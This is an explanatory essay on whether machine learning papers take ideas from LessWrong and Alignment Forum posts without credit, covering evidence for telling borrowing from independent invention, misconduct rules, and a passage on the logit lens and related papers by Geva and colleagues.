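# AI safety forum ideas in academic papers: uncredited borrowing or independent invention?

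## What is the complaint, and who makes it?

AI safety research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people intend and cause no serious harm. Much of it is published in conference papers, like other computer science research, but a good deal also appears on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers write up their ideas in a style closer to blog posts. Some people who write there worry that academics in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, can publish forum ideas as their own.

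### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded LessWrong, the older site, in early 2009. He stocked it with essays he had written for *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. According to the history on the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement, LessWrong declined from about 2013 and relaunched in late 2017 with new software and full-time staff. The best-known disputes over credit concern ideas from after the relaunch.

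LessWrong's declared subject is still human reasoning. According to its welcome page, AI became a topic because Yudkowsky worked on it and because many members decided years ago that it would matter enormously. Anyone can register and submit a post, under a pseudonym if they like, but moderators screen newcomers. One moderator told a newcomer that a lot of academic work "isn't really the right fit" because it lacks the background assumptions about argument that the community cares about.

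The Alignment Forum is narrower than LessWrong. "Alignment" means getting an AI system's goals to match those of the people it serves. The LessWrong team launched the site on 29 October 2018, after a trial period, and Habryka (2018) explained how the two sites fit together in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. Every post on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Readers vote on posts, and LessWrong shows two totals ("karma"), one for all voters and one for Alignment Forum members.

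Membership is hard to get. According to an FAQ from about 2021, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the forum had 50 to 100 members, from organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Everyone else can submit work and wait a few days for a decision. Working professionally on alignment is not enough to qualify. One researcher was not admitted despite having a long survey of interpretability papers on the forum, and complained publicly in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*.

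The people with the freest access to the Alignment Forum include staff of laboratories that publish machine learning papers, so forum ideas can easily get into papers. This also blurs the line between "the forums" and "academia", since one person may write for both in the same month.

### Post, preprint, paper

A forum post goes public when its author submits it, or a little later if a moderator must review it first. It can take any form and be any length. Many posts have scattered links instead of a paper's reference list, and the author can edit the post after publication. Readers judge it publicly by voting and commenting.

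A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review or without it, usually on arXiv, a free online archive. Volunteer moderators check that a submission belongs there and looks like research, and a first-time author may need an established author to vouch for them, but nobody reviews the claims at this stage. A preprint therefore differs from a forum post mainly in form. It has a dated text whose earlier versions stay available, a reference list, usually a discussion of related work, and a listing in the databases that count citations.

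Turning a forum post into a paper takes work. Issa Rice, who wrote a forum post about why people work on one branch of alignment theory, guessed that he spent under 20 hours writing it, though he had done most of the thinking earlier, on another project. He then logged 89 hours turning it into a preprint. His co-author David Manheim put in perhaps 20 to 60 more, and said that much of the conversion time went on additional writing, figures and citations. Some of the scholarship that readers expect of a paper was therefore added only during the conversion.

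A peer-reviewed paper has also got past referees. In machine learning the main venues are annual conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Several researchers read each manuscript, usually without knowing whose it is, and the organisers accept a minority. The process takes months and lets plenty of errors through. Referees are supposed to ask whether a paper leaves out earlier work, but a referee who never reads LessWrong will not notice that a LessWrong post is missing.

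It is less clear whether a post is a publication that others are obliged to cite, and the founders of the Alignment Forum supported both views in their FAQ. They argued that journals and conferences may have been the best method in the past, but that immediate publication and open rating now looked more promising, and that the forum should become the field's archive and library. They also told authors they were welcome to post anything they would bring up with a colleague in the lab. An author who sees the forum as a library will expect a citation, while a reader who sees it as lab conversation may feel no duty to cite it or may think a line of thanks is enough. In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, a student asked in November 2024 how to justify citing LessWrong in a dissertation. One reply was that it depends on the post, since some resemble primary sources or news reports and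 others resemble papers that have not been peer reviewed.

### The complaint and its holders

The older complaint about credit is that forum writers rename ideas academics already had. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia*, traced how much of Yudkowsky's writing mirrors existing scholarship. A later thread, *What are some ideas that LessWrong has reinvented?*, includes the researcher Stephen Casper's example of "superposition", the forums' name for a neural network representing more concepts than it has neurons.

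The counter-complaint is that the forum had the idea first and an academic paper later presented it with little or no acknowledgement. This is uncredited borrowing if its authors took the idea from a source they don't cite, and independent invention if they reached it without encountering the source, directly or second-hand. The published paper can look the same in both cases.

In August 2022, the AI safety researcher Jan Brauner published a post urging forum authors to upload their better work to arXiv, mainly so that more people would find, read and cite it. Among what he called smaller benefits, he wrote that a preprint firmly establishes whose contribution something is. He worried that if an author had published an idea only as a forum post, another researcher might extend it slightly and take credit for all of it, on the ground that forum posts do not count.

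He marked the thought as "not sure" and ended it with a question mark. He didn't name a paper, an author or a lost idea. The replies under his post discussed formatting, the habits of arXiv's moderators and how many hours of work a post should contain before it is worth uploading, but none gave an example of what he feared. His remark is good evidence that a well-connected researcher thought such a loss possible, but not that it had happened to anyone.

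A participant in another LessWrong discussion, about whether alignment researchers should write for academic audiences, made the complaint more bluntly. He warned that only posting leaves you "vulnerable to having your ideas stolen", because of how academic prestige works, and that you will certainly get fewer citations. He was answering a suggestion that leaving work half-explained on a forum would protect an idea, because others who want to pursue it must come and talk to the researcher, and more skilled competitors stay out.

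The two claims may each hold for a different kind of post. A post that depends on years of shared background is hard for an outsider to use or take ideas from, while anyone who can run the code can use a post that describes a simple operation on a public model and includes the code. If ideas do reach academic papers without credit, they probably come from the second kind of post, which includes those on the logit lens and activation addition.

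Both warnings are advice to forum authors. Neither Brauner nor the participant in the other thread accused a particular academic of anything.

Accusations that name a paper are hard to find, and the clearest one is mostly about the message board 4chan, not an AI safety forum. It concerns chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The blog Virtual Uncle dates the technique to July 2020, when anonymous 4chan users were playing *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure that ran on OpenAI's model GPT-3. The blog says they found that characters who talked through a problem aloud got mathematics and logic questions right far more often. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". According to the blog, they initially claimed to be first, softened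 the claim after people produced dated forum records, and never credited either the 4chan players or a separate write-up on LessWrong.

This is thin evidence of borrowing. The blog is a weak source, and a public answer from Wei and colleagues is not easy to find. One would also expect authors who learned of the earlier discovery only after publishing to soften their claim of priority. According to the blog itself, the LessWrong write-up was independent. If that is right, at least two sets of people found the trick separately within about eighteen months, and a third could have too. The journalist Alex Reisner covered the same story in *The Atlantic* in April 2026, but he accuses the industry at large. In his summary, AI companies are copying something that gamers on 4chan invented.

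People mostly voice the complaint as a general suspicion and rarely name anyone. It could still be true, since researchers have reasons to avoid accusing colleagues who may referee their next paper, and a wronged author may not think a dispute is worth the trouble. But the accusers have mostly not compared dates and reference lists, so the charge still needs to be checked against them for each idea.

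### Missing citations and misplaced credit

People who say that a forum idea "didn't get credit" can mean two quite different things.

People who make this complaint may mean that a paper uses an idea that had appeared in a forum post and does not cite the post. That is a complaint against particular authors. Anyone can check the reference list, but it is harder to find out whether those authors knew about the post.

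Or they may mean that papers do cite the post, but the field credits the idea to a later paper. This can happen without any author doing anything wrong, because later writers cite whatever they read first or whatever looks most like a proper source. The forums' lack of easy support for citing posts in academic papers, which Leon Lang pointed out in January 2023 in *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, made this worse. One paper's reference list can't settle this complaint, because misplaced credit shows up in how third parties write about the idea.

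Brauner's fear belongs partly to both. Someone could build a little on a post and claim the whole as their own, while still citing the post for some minor detail.

Credit can also drift toward the forums. In early 2023 a LessWrong post became known for " SolidGoldMagikarp", one of several odd strings that made GPT models behave erratically. A contributor to *What are some ideas that LessWrong has reinvented?* observed that the post cites earlier work on such strings, but that people discussing the phenomenon sometimes leave that work out.

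### Some technical vocabulary

Several of the disputed ideas concern language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model estimates what comes next in a text, which software has split into pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may be several. Each model has a fixed list of tokens (GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257) and gives each one a probability of coming next. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

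A language model processes text through layers, which are steps that run in a fixed order between input and output. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token in the text and outputs an updated list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each layer of the largest GPT-2 produces 1,600 per token. Normally, a final calculation converts the activations into probabilities only after the last layer. But researchers with access to the model can read the activations at any layer while it runs. They can also change them at one layer and let the remaining layers continue from there.

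A layer's effect on its input depends on the model's weights. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of them. Activations change with every input, but the weights stay the same once the model is in use. Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program feeds the model text, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token, and computes a penalty of −ln *p*. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process an enormous number of times.

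The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. For a language model at this stage, it is the average penalty. For a system that learns by acting, such as a game-player, it is usually the total reward. Safety researchers also use "objective" for a goal that the trained system pursues, and the two can differ. Suppose a chess program earns a point for every win and trains only against weak opponents. Grabbing pieces wins nearly all of those games, so training might produce a program that plays to capture as much as possible. The difference would go unnoticed until a strong opponent offered it a pawn as a trap.

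## What evidence separates borrowing from independent invention?

A paper may resemble a forum post it doesn't cite for several reasons, and some of them don't involve borrowing from the post.

### Possible histories

The easy case is a paper whose authors read a forum post, built on it and cited it. Any dispute is then about whether the citation gave enough credit. In uncredited borrowing, the authors also read the post and build on it, but they don't cite it.

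Independent invention is easier to believe when the post and the paper both build on the same earlier work. Suppose a 2015 paper describes a trick for image-recognition software. A forum author tries it on a language model in 2020, and a university group that knows the 2015 paper tries the same thing in 2022. The two write-ups will look alike because both draw on the 2015 paper, which the group should cite. A thorough search might also have turned up the forum post, but failing to find it isn't borrowing.

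An idea can also come from a forum post without the paper's authors knowing it. Someone may read a post, forget it, and later mistake the idea for their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a version with a go-between. A senior colleague gives advice shaped by a paper they read decades ago and have forgotten, and the person who takes the advice has never seen the paper. A forum idea could spread the same way if one lab member reads LessWrong and mentions the idea over lunch. The go-between can also be a language model that was trained on the post.

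Unwitting transfer makes a complaint hard to investigate because the forum author is right that the idea came from the post, while the researchers who wrote the paper sincerely believe they thought of it themselves.

### Clues in the record

Dates are the first thing to check, because a paper can't have taken its idea from a post that appeared after the work was finished. The relevant date for the paper is that of its first public preprint, since a conference may publish the final version many months later. If the preprint appeared only a few weeks after the post, that favours independence, because experiments take time and conferences treat papers that appear so close together as concurrent work. A gap of two years makes borrowing possible but doesn't show that it happened.

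Proof of access is also evidence of borrowing. An author may have commented under the post, cited it elsewhere, or shared an office with the person who wrote it. This matters a lot if the author might otherwise never have heard of the forums, but less for staff at a laboratory where everyone reads them, because they had access to thousands of posts and can't have borrowed from all of them.

Shared details that the writers had no particular reason to choose are better evidence of borrowing than agreement on a correct idea. Two students who give the same right answer in an exam may each have worked it out, but the same strange wrong answer suggests copying. In papers, such details include a coined term, an odd example sentence, an arbitrary setting or an error that the later paper repeats. A difference in approach suggests independent invention. *The (Re?)Emergence of New Ideas in the Field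 of Organizational Studies* follows two pairs of researchers who published similar explanations of how organisations work in 1977. The pairs had never met, and they approached the subject from different frames.

How far an idea goes beyond older work also matters. Several people will probably reach an idea that is one short step from a result everybody in the field knows, but independent invention is harder to believe when the idea needs an unusual combination of steps. This distance is easy to misjudge, because most ideas look obvious once someone has explained them.

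An author's admission that the idea came from a post nearly settles the matter, because it goes against the author's interest. A denial is weaker evidence, because both a borrower hiding the source and an honest person who had forgotten the post would deny it. Dated records are better evidence than memory, and notes or code that contain the idea and predate the post leave little doubt that the idea was independent of it.

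### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift an opinion. It is easiest to use with odds. Take two hypotheses about a paper: that its authors drew on an earlier forum post by some route (descent), or that they did not (independence). Then

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if descent) ÷ (chance of the evidence if independence).

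In this example, which uses invented numbers, a paper appears two years after a post on the same subject and does not cite it. Before reading the paper, a reader puts the chance that it drew on the post at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The reader then finds the post's general idea in the paper. Authors who drew on the post would include that idea 90 percent of the time, but 30 percent of authors who had never seen the post would also include it, because it is a natural next step from older work. The ratio is 90 ÷ 30 = 3, so the odds triple to 3 to 9, or 1 to 3.

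Now the reader notices that the paper also uses an odd two-word name that the post's author made up. Of authors who drew on the post, 40 percent would keep the name, compared with only 1 in 500 of those who had the same idea independently. The shared name is therefore 200 times as likely (0.40 ÷ 0.002) if the paper drew on the post.

| What the reader finds | Chance if descent | Chance if independence | Ratio | Probability of descent afterwards |
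| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | | | | 10% |
| The same general idea | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| The same idea and the same coined term | 40% | 0.2% | 200 | 98.5% |
| The same idea but a different term | 60% | 99.8% | 0.6 | 17% |

The first three rows show why a shared term is much stronger evidence of borrowing than a shared idea. The last row shows that a missing term is only weak evidence of independent invention, because borrowers can rename ideas.

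The result depends heavily on the estimate that 0.2 percent of independent authors would use the name. If the name was already in an old textbook, perhaps 10 percent would use it. The ratio then falls to 4 and the probability of descent to 57 percent. So one has to check that the forum author coined a shared term before treating it as evidence of descent.

The example also doesn't distinguish borrowing from unwitting transfer. A name can spread by word of mouth or through another paper, so authors may use it without ever having heard of the post. The 98.5 percent probability that the idea came from the post includes these cases, in which the authors did nothing wrong.

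### How often do people discover the same thing?

The 10 percent starting point was also made up. Knowing how often researchers reach the same result separately would help in choosing a better one. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. Robert K. Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, called them "multiples" and assembled 264. He argued that they were the normal pattern in science. Famous examples include Newton and Leibniz on calculus, and Darwin and Wallace on natural selection.

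Lists of independent discoveries show that coincidence happens, but not how often. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. They also depend on what counts as the same idea. Critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas on this point, according to an article by the management scholar Michaël Bikard in INSEAD Knowledge.

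*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) describes an automated way to find simultaneous discoveries. When later papers repeatedly cite the same two papers side by side in one set of brackets, Bikard takes it as a sign that the two report the same finding. Clancy recounts that this produced 10,927 pairs from the biomedical database PubMed. The paired papers have similar wording and close dates, and journals often printed them back to back. The method suits studies of why one twin becomes famous and the other doesn't, but it reveals little about how often simultaneous discoveries happen, because it considers only papers with at least five citations. It would also miss the pairs that matter most here, because a forum post that later authors never cite can't appear in brackets beside a paper.

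The best measurement of independent discovery comes from Hill and Stein (2025), *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists upload each finished structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until about the time the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same structure while each other's work is still hidden, neither can have copied it from the archive. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent. At this late stage, a given team had about a 3 percent chance of a rival publishing first.

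Figures from other fields are of the same order. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, and 63 percent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2 percent said it had happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through that project, which makes the risk of being beaten to a result about 2.5 percent per project.

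Painter and colleagues listed the technical words that entered evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use. Of these 3,488 words, 197 (5.6 percent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this overstates the rate of independent discovery, because one author can use a new word in two papers. Researchers had also imported most of the words from other fields, which gave separate papers a common source. In the forum cases, then, two authors can easily import the same word separately, but separately inventing the same word should be much rarer.

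Even if only 2 or 3 percent of papers match an earlier forum post by chance, coincidence could still explain most of the matches. People complain only about papers that resemble a post, so the relevant figure is the share of those papers that match by chance. For example, if 25 out of 1,000 papers matched an earlier post by chance and 10 matched because their authors borrowed, coincidence would explain 25 of the 35 matches. Nobody has measured how many papers borrow from forum posts without credit, so the real share is unknown.

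The rate also varies with the idea. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2 or 3 percent a year, there is a better than even chance that nobody will within twenty years. At 10 percent a year, the chance that nobody will is 12 percent. Important ideas are probably closer to 10 percent, because more people work on problems that look promising. For example, more research teams study proteins whose known features predict many citations. Forum ideas that people argue over have mostly turned out to matter, which makes independent invention more likely, though the increase is smaller for ideas that seemed unpromising when the post came out.

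Wars provide some evidence that separation between research communities also matters. In the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the topics on the two sides drifted apart. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans barely knew. The statistician Persi Diaconis said that a Soviet colleague could help with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. The forums and academic machine learning are far less isolated, since some of the same people write for both. If they were as cut off as those wartime communities, we would expect them to drift apart too, and a close match would point to contact.

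Hill and Stein also found that structural biologists overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the citations it loses them. They asked 822 of them to imagine having just submitted a paper. On average, respondents guessed a 27 percent chance that a rival would publish first, about nine times the real figure. They also expected the losing paper to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, when the actual gap was 21 percent. Forum authors may overestimate the danger in a similar way, but nobody seems to have asked them.

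When a prominent laboratory beat a little-known one in a race, it received 65 percent of the pair's citations. When the little-known laboratory won, it received only 46 percent. A forum author without a university job could similarly lose credit to a better-known group, even if the group had never seen the author's post.

These figures may not apply well to machine learning. A protein has one correct shape, so it's easy to tell when two teams have found the same thing. "Reading a model's intermediate activations" is a looser description, so two researchers may disagree about whether a paper repeats an idea or presents a related one.

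### Ideas that arrive through a chatbot

Language models complicate these tests because they can pass on an idea without its source. Earp and colleagues imagine a scholar who asks a chatbot for help with an argument and gets back a paragraph that expresses it perfectly. The paragraph closely follows a little-known 1975 paper by an author named Smith, which the scholar has never read and the chatbot doesn't mention. The scholar then publishes the argument without crediting Smith.

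They argue that how much blame the scholar deserves depends on how Smith's idea got into the chatbot's answer. If the scholar pasted in Smith's article, or one that cites it, and didn't read it properly, that is ordinary carelessness. If the chatbot found the article through a search tool, the scholar could have traced the idea, at least in principle. The hardest case is where Smith's text was in the training data and influenced the model's weights. The scholar then has nothing to look up, and the company that built the model may not be able to trace the idea either.

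Even then, the paragraph may not have come from Smith. A model will almost certainly have learned a text that appears everywhere, such as the Bible, but one obscure article influences it much less. The model might have produced the same paragraph if Smith had never written her article. So a model could also invent an idea independently, and this is harder to test than with people, who can at least search their notes. Most forum posts probably influence a model about as little as Smith's article does, though a much-discussed post falls somewhere between her article and the Bible.

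If the scholar discloses that a chatbot helped, readers won't give the scholar too much credit, but they still won't credit Smith. They will also miss any criticism of her paper, and may repeat an error that someone corrected decades ago. Earp and colleagues suggest that scholars use plagiarism software or academic search tools to check chatbot text for unacknowledged sources.

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) gives reason to doubt that such checks work. Its experiment used 50 AI-generated research documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 proposals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, using another team's published method, and took the other 14 documents from the showcase examples of two earlier projects. Thirteen experts in language processing looked for matching earlier work and scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that corresponded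 step by step to one or two existing papers. A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to ask whether they agreed.

The source authors confirmed copying in 12 of the 50 proposals, or 24 percent. Including cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors, the figure was 36 percent. In an earlier study, other experts rated proposals from the same method as more novel than human-written ones, but nobody had told them to look for copying.

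Being told to look for borrowing could also have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more, so the 24 percent figure is safer. The sample is small, Gupta and Pruthi recruited the experts through their own contacts, and the rate may differ for 2026 models.

A showcase proposal titled "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" matched, step by step, a 2023 paper on estimating how sure a language model is of its answers. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph" in the proposal, so a search for the paper's vocabulary would have found nothing. Because models routinely reword things, a shared coined term, the best clue in the worked example, can disappear without anyone meaning to hide it.

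Gupta and Pruthi also had a model disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals and tested whether software could catch them. When language models were given a disguised proposal together with its source, they recognised the copying about 89 percent of the time. When they first had to find the source through an academic search engine, one model caught 51 percent and another 69 percent. On a subset of 36 proposals, Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none. Finding the source was harder than recognising the copying, and it would probably be harder still for a forum post, which academic databases may not cover.

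The source authors confirmed that proposals resembled their own methods, but they could not know whether the model had learned those methods from them. The procedure that produced the new proposals also retrieved published papers before generating ideas, so a source might have come from that search rather than from the model's training. The 24 percent figure measures how often a finished document closely matches earlier work, and some of those matches could be independent.

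Borrowing through a chatbot matters only for recent papers, because few researchers were drafting papers with chatbots before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If a 2021 paper resembles a 2020 post, any indirect borrowing probably happened through a colleague.

### When is a missing citation misconduct?

The US government's definition of plagiarism covers ideas. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines it in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) as "the appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit". These rules, overseen by the department's Office of Research Integrity (ORI), apply to allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026. They bind only biomedical and behavioural research with Public Health Service funding, so most machine learning papers fall outside them, but they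 are a useful yardstick because they set out what an accuser would have to prove.

Ideas come first in the list, but the detail that follows is mostly about copied sentences. An older policy, ORI (1994), more specifically counted the unauthorised use of ideas as theft when someone had obtained them through "a privileged communication", such as reviewing another scientist's manuscript or grant application. A public forum post is not privileged, so it is far from the typical case, but it could still fall under the definition because the policy gives privileged communication as an example, not a limit.

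Both texts exclude disputes over authorship or credit. ORI had in mind former collaborators who developed something together and each kept using it after they parted. Ownership of such work is seldom clear, and the shared history suggests that each agreed to the other's use of it. Two people who worked out an idea together in forum comments might be in a similar position.

A finding of misconduct has further conditions, according to the August 2026 text of eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The conduct must depart significantly from what the research community accepts. The person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly (with indifference to a known risk). The institution must prove that the allegation is more likely true than not, and it must weigh any credible evidence of honest error, which the rules exclude from misconduct.

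In the worked example, a 98.5 percent probability of descent would easily pass the "more likely than not" test. But the institution would still have to prove that the authors knew where the idea came from or ignored a risk they were aware of, and a shared term is weak evidence of either. It would also have to show that leaving out a forum post departs significantly from accepted practice, which is difficult when researchers disagree about whether posts need citing.

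An author who invented the idea independently has appropriated nothing. An author who read a forum post and forgot it has used someone else's idea unknowingly. An author who remembered the post and left it out to look original meets the description of misconduct, if that can be proved. An author who left it out believing that blog posts don't need to be cited is harder to classify, because they knew the source but may have been following the habits of their field.

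Standards differ on whether plagiarism requires intent. The American Association of University Professors, quoted in ORI's *Avoiding plagiarism, self-plagiarism, and other questionable writing practices*, requires an intention to pass the work off as one's own. Earp and colleagues say that most scholarly codes treat plagiarism as misconduct whether or not the copying was deliberate, and they distinguish the harm of giving someone unearned credit from the harm of denying credit to the person who earned it. An honest omission can do both, so a forum author may have a fair grievance against someone who has broken no rule. In that case, the paper's authors can add the citation to a revised preprint without anyone having to establish what they remembered.

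## Did the logit lens lose its credit?

The logit lens is a good first case for these tests because it is one short calculation, which is easy to recognise under another name. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT*, a LessWrong post published in August 2020 with a notebook of runnable code.

### How it works

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It uses the same table, a matrix called *W*, to turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers into tokens at the end. In the largest version, *W* has a row of 1,600 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens.

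At the start, the software looks up the row for each token in the text. The layers then change these numbers step by step. After the last layer, the software compares the result with every row of *W* by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Each token gets a score this way, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the 50,257 logits into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = e^(logit of *i*) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

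If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, that token is about 7.4 times as likely, because e² ≈ 7.4.

In his post, nostalgebraist applied this final calculation to the middle layers too:

logit lens at layer *k* = softmax(LayerNorm(*h*ₖ) × *W*ᵀ)

Here *h*ₖ is the list of 1,600 numbers after layer *k*, *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, and LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model also applies before its normal output. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's real prediction.

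At any earlier layer, the formula leaves something out. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write this out using the fact that each transformer layer adds its own contribution to whatever it receives:

*h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + *F*ₖ(*h*ₖ)

The final list is therefore *h*ₖ plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it shows what the model would predict if the later layers did nothing.

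One of the post's examples uses the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3, which describes GPT-3 as an autoregressive language model. GPT-2 processes "autoregressive" in pieces, so after reading "aut" it should predict "oregressive". At some middle layers, the logit lens gives "oreceptor" as the most likely continuation, which would form "autoreceptor", an unrelated word for a kind of receptor on nerve cells. At later layers, the top token changes to "oregressive". After "model with 175", where the correct next word is "billion", a middle layer gives "million" and the final layers predict a comma, so the lens also shows how the model arrives at a wrong answer.

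In the post, the earliest layers generally gave nonsense or very simple guesses, the middle layers often gave words of the right type, and the later layers refined them. The activations almost never decoded to the word the model had just read. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected them to change gradually from resembling the input in the early layers to resembling the output in the late ones.

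It wasn't obvious that the calculation would work. As the post points out, a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but scramble its numbers differently at every layer. No information would be lost, but applying *W* to the middle layers would produce gibberish. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

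The post opens by describing the observation as one "which I have not seen made elsewhere".

### What already existed

Several older lines of research came close to the logit lens. Engineers had built early-exit networks, which can stop and give an answer at an intermediate layer, usually to save computing time. Belrose and colleagues note that these methods require changes to training, so they can't be used to study a model that is already trained.

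Researchers had also used probes, which are small classifiers trained to extract information from a layer's activations. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a probe for each layer of image-recognition networks. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019), van Aken and Löser used probing tasks to study BERT, Google's 2018 language model, layer by layer, and found that its processing passes through phases resembling the stages of older language software. But a probe learns from extra data, so when it succeeds, it can be unclear whether the information was already in a usable form or the probe did much of the computation. The logit lens needs no training because it uses a matrix the model already contains.

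The idea that layers successively refine a guess also predates the logit lens. nostalgebraist compares his finding with Universal Transformers, an earlier design whose creators described it in those terms, and Belrose and colleagues trace the same view to a 2017 paper by Stanisław Jastrzębski and others. The new, or nearly new, step was to read the guesses as words at every layer of a trained language model.

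The closest precedent for the logit lens appeared in January 2020, seven months before the post. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied BERT's output layer to the activations of every other layer, without further training. This is the same operation on a different model. They presented it as "a brand new way" to analyse such models.

The result was nearly the opposite of what the post found in GPT-2. In most of the models Kao and colleagues tested, decoding the intermediate layers reproduced the input sentence with more than 80 percent of tokens correct. Given "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", layer 5 of BERT produced "it was s a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements". Kao and colleagues could not explain why the larger version of BERT did much worse.

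The difference between BERT and GPT-2 probably comes from their training. BERT learns to reconstruct sentences with some words hidden, so its list of numbers for each position should end up representing the word at that position, whereas GPT-2's should end up representing the next word. Kao and colleagues therefore recovered the text the model had been given, while the logit lens recovered its unfinished predictions. Because neighbouring layers seemed to work in similar ways, Kao and colleagues also duplicated some layers and retrained the longer model, which raised its score on a question-answering test by about one point.

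So nostalgebraist was wrong to think the operation was new, though he may well have been the first to see what it shows in a model that predicts the next word. There's little sign that he took it from Kao and colleagues. He expected the early layers to look like the input, which is what they had found in BERT, and a reader of their paper would have had an obvious reason to mention that GPT-2 behaves differently. If he hadn't seen it, he and Kao's team invented the operation independently within seven months of each other.

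### The papers by Geva and colleagues

The paper most likely to raise a suspicion of borrowing appeared in December 2020, four months after the post. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied a part of each transformer layer that processes one token at a time, called the feed-forward layer. They described it as a memory made of paired lists of numbers. One list in each pair, the key, detects a pattern in the text, and the other, the value, is what the layer adds when the pattern is present:

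output = *f*(*x* · *k*₁)*v*₁ + *f*(*x* · *k*₂)*v*₂ + …

Here *x* is the incoming list of activations, each *k* is a key, each *v* is a value, and *f* is a function that usually sets negative numbers to zero. Their 16-layer model, trained on Wikipedia text, had 4,096 such pairs per layer.

To find out what a value does, they multiplied it by the model's output matrix and applied softmax, which turned it into a list of word probabilities. The arithmetic is the same as in the logit lens, but a value is part of the model's weights, while the logit lens post decoded activations. Later in the paper, they also decoded the layers' outputs this way. They cite no source for the step.

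They then checked whether each value's top word was the word that followed its key's pattern in the training text. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 up, the agreement rate rose to about 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent for a random word.

Forum readers noticed the resemblance within months. In April 2021, Dai, Dong and colleagues reported in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that particular neurons in BERT's feed-forward layers store facts, such as that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan. They found these neurons by estimating how much each one contributed to the right answer, a different method from the logit lens. But they also tried to change a stored fact by adding the list of numbers that represents a word to the weights, which makes sense only if the weights and the words use the same numerical code.

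The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the paper on the Alignment Forum in May 2021, in a post also called *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers*. He thought the logit lens post had "independently" suggested the same picture of how these models work. A commenter pointed readers to the earlier paper by Geva and colleagues and found it "very intriguing that you can just decode the value distributions" in the manner of the logit lens. Nobody in the discussion suggested that either paper should have cited the logit lens post. Most of the discussion was about whether the evidence for knowledge neurons was any good. The longest comment was sceptical, and Hubinger added a note to his post calling its objections quite reasonable.

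*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, March 2022) converted a token's activations "at any layer" into word probabilities by applying the model's final calculation. This is the same formula as in the forum post, except for LayerNorm, which the researchers left out of the notation and tested separately. They credited the formula to Geva and colleagues' previous paper.

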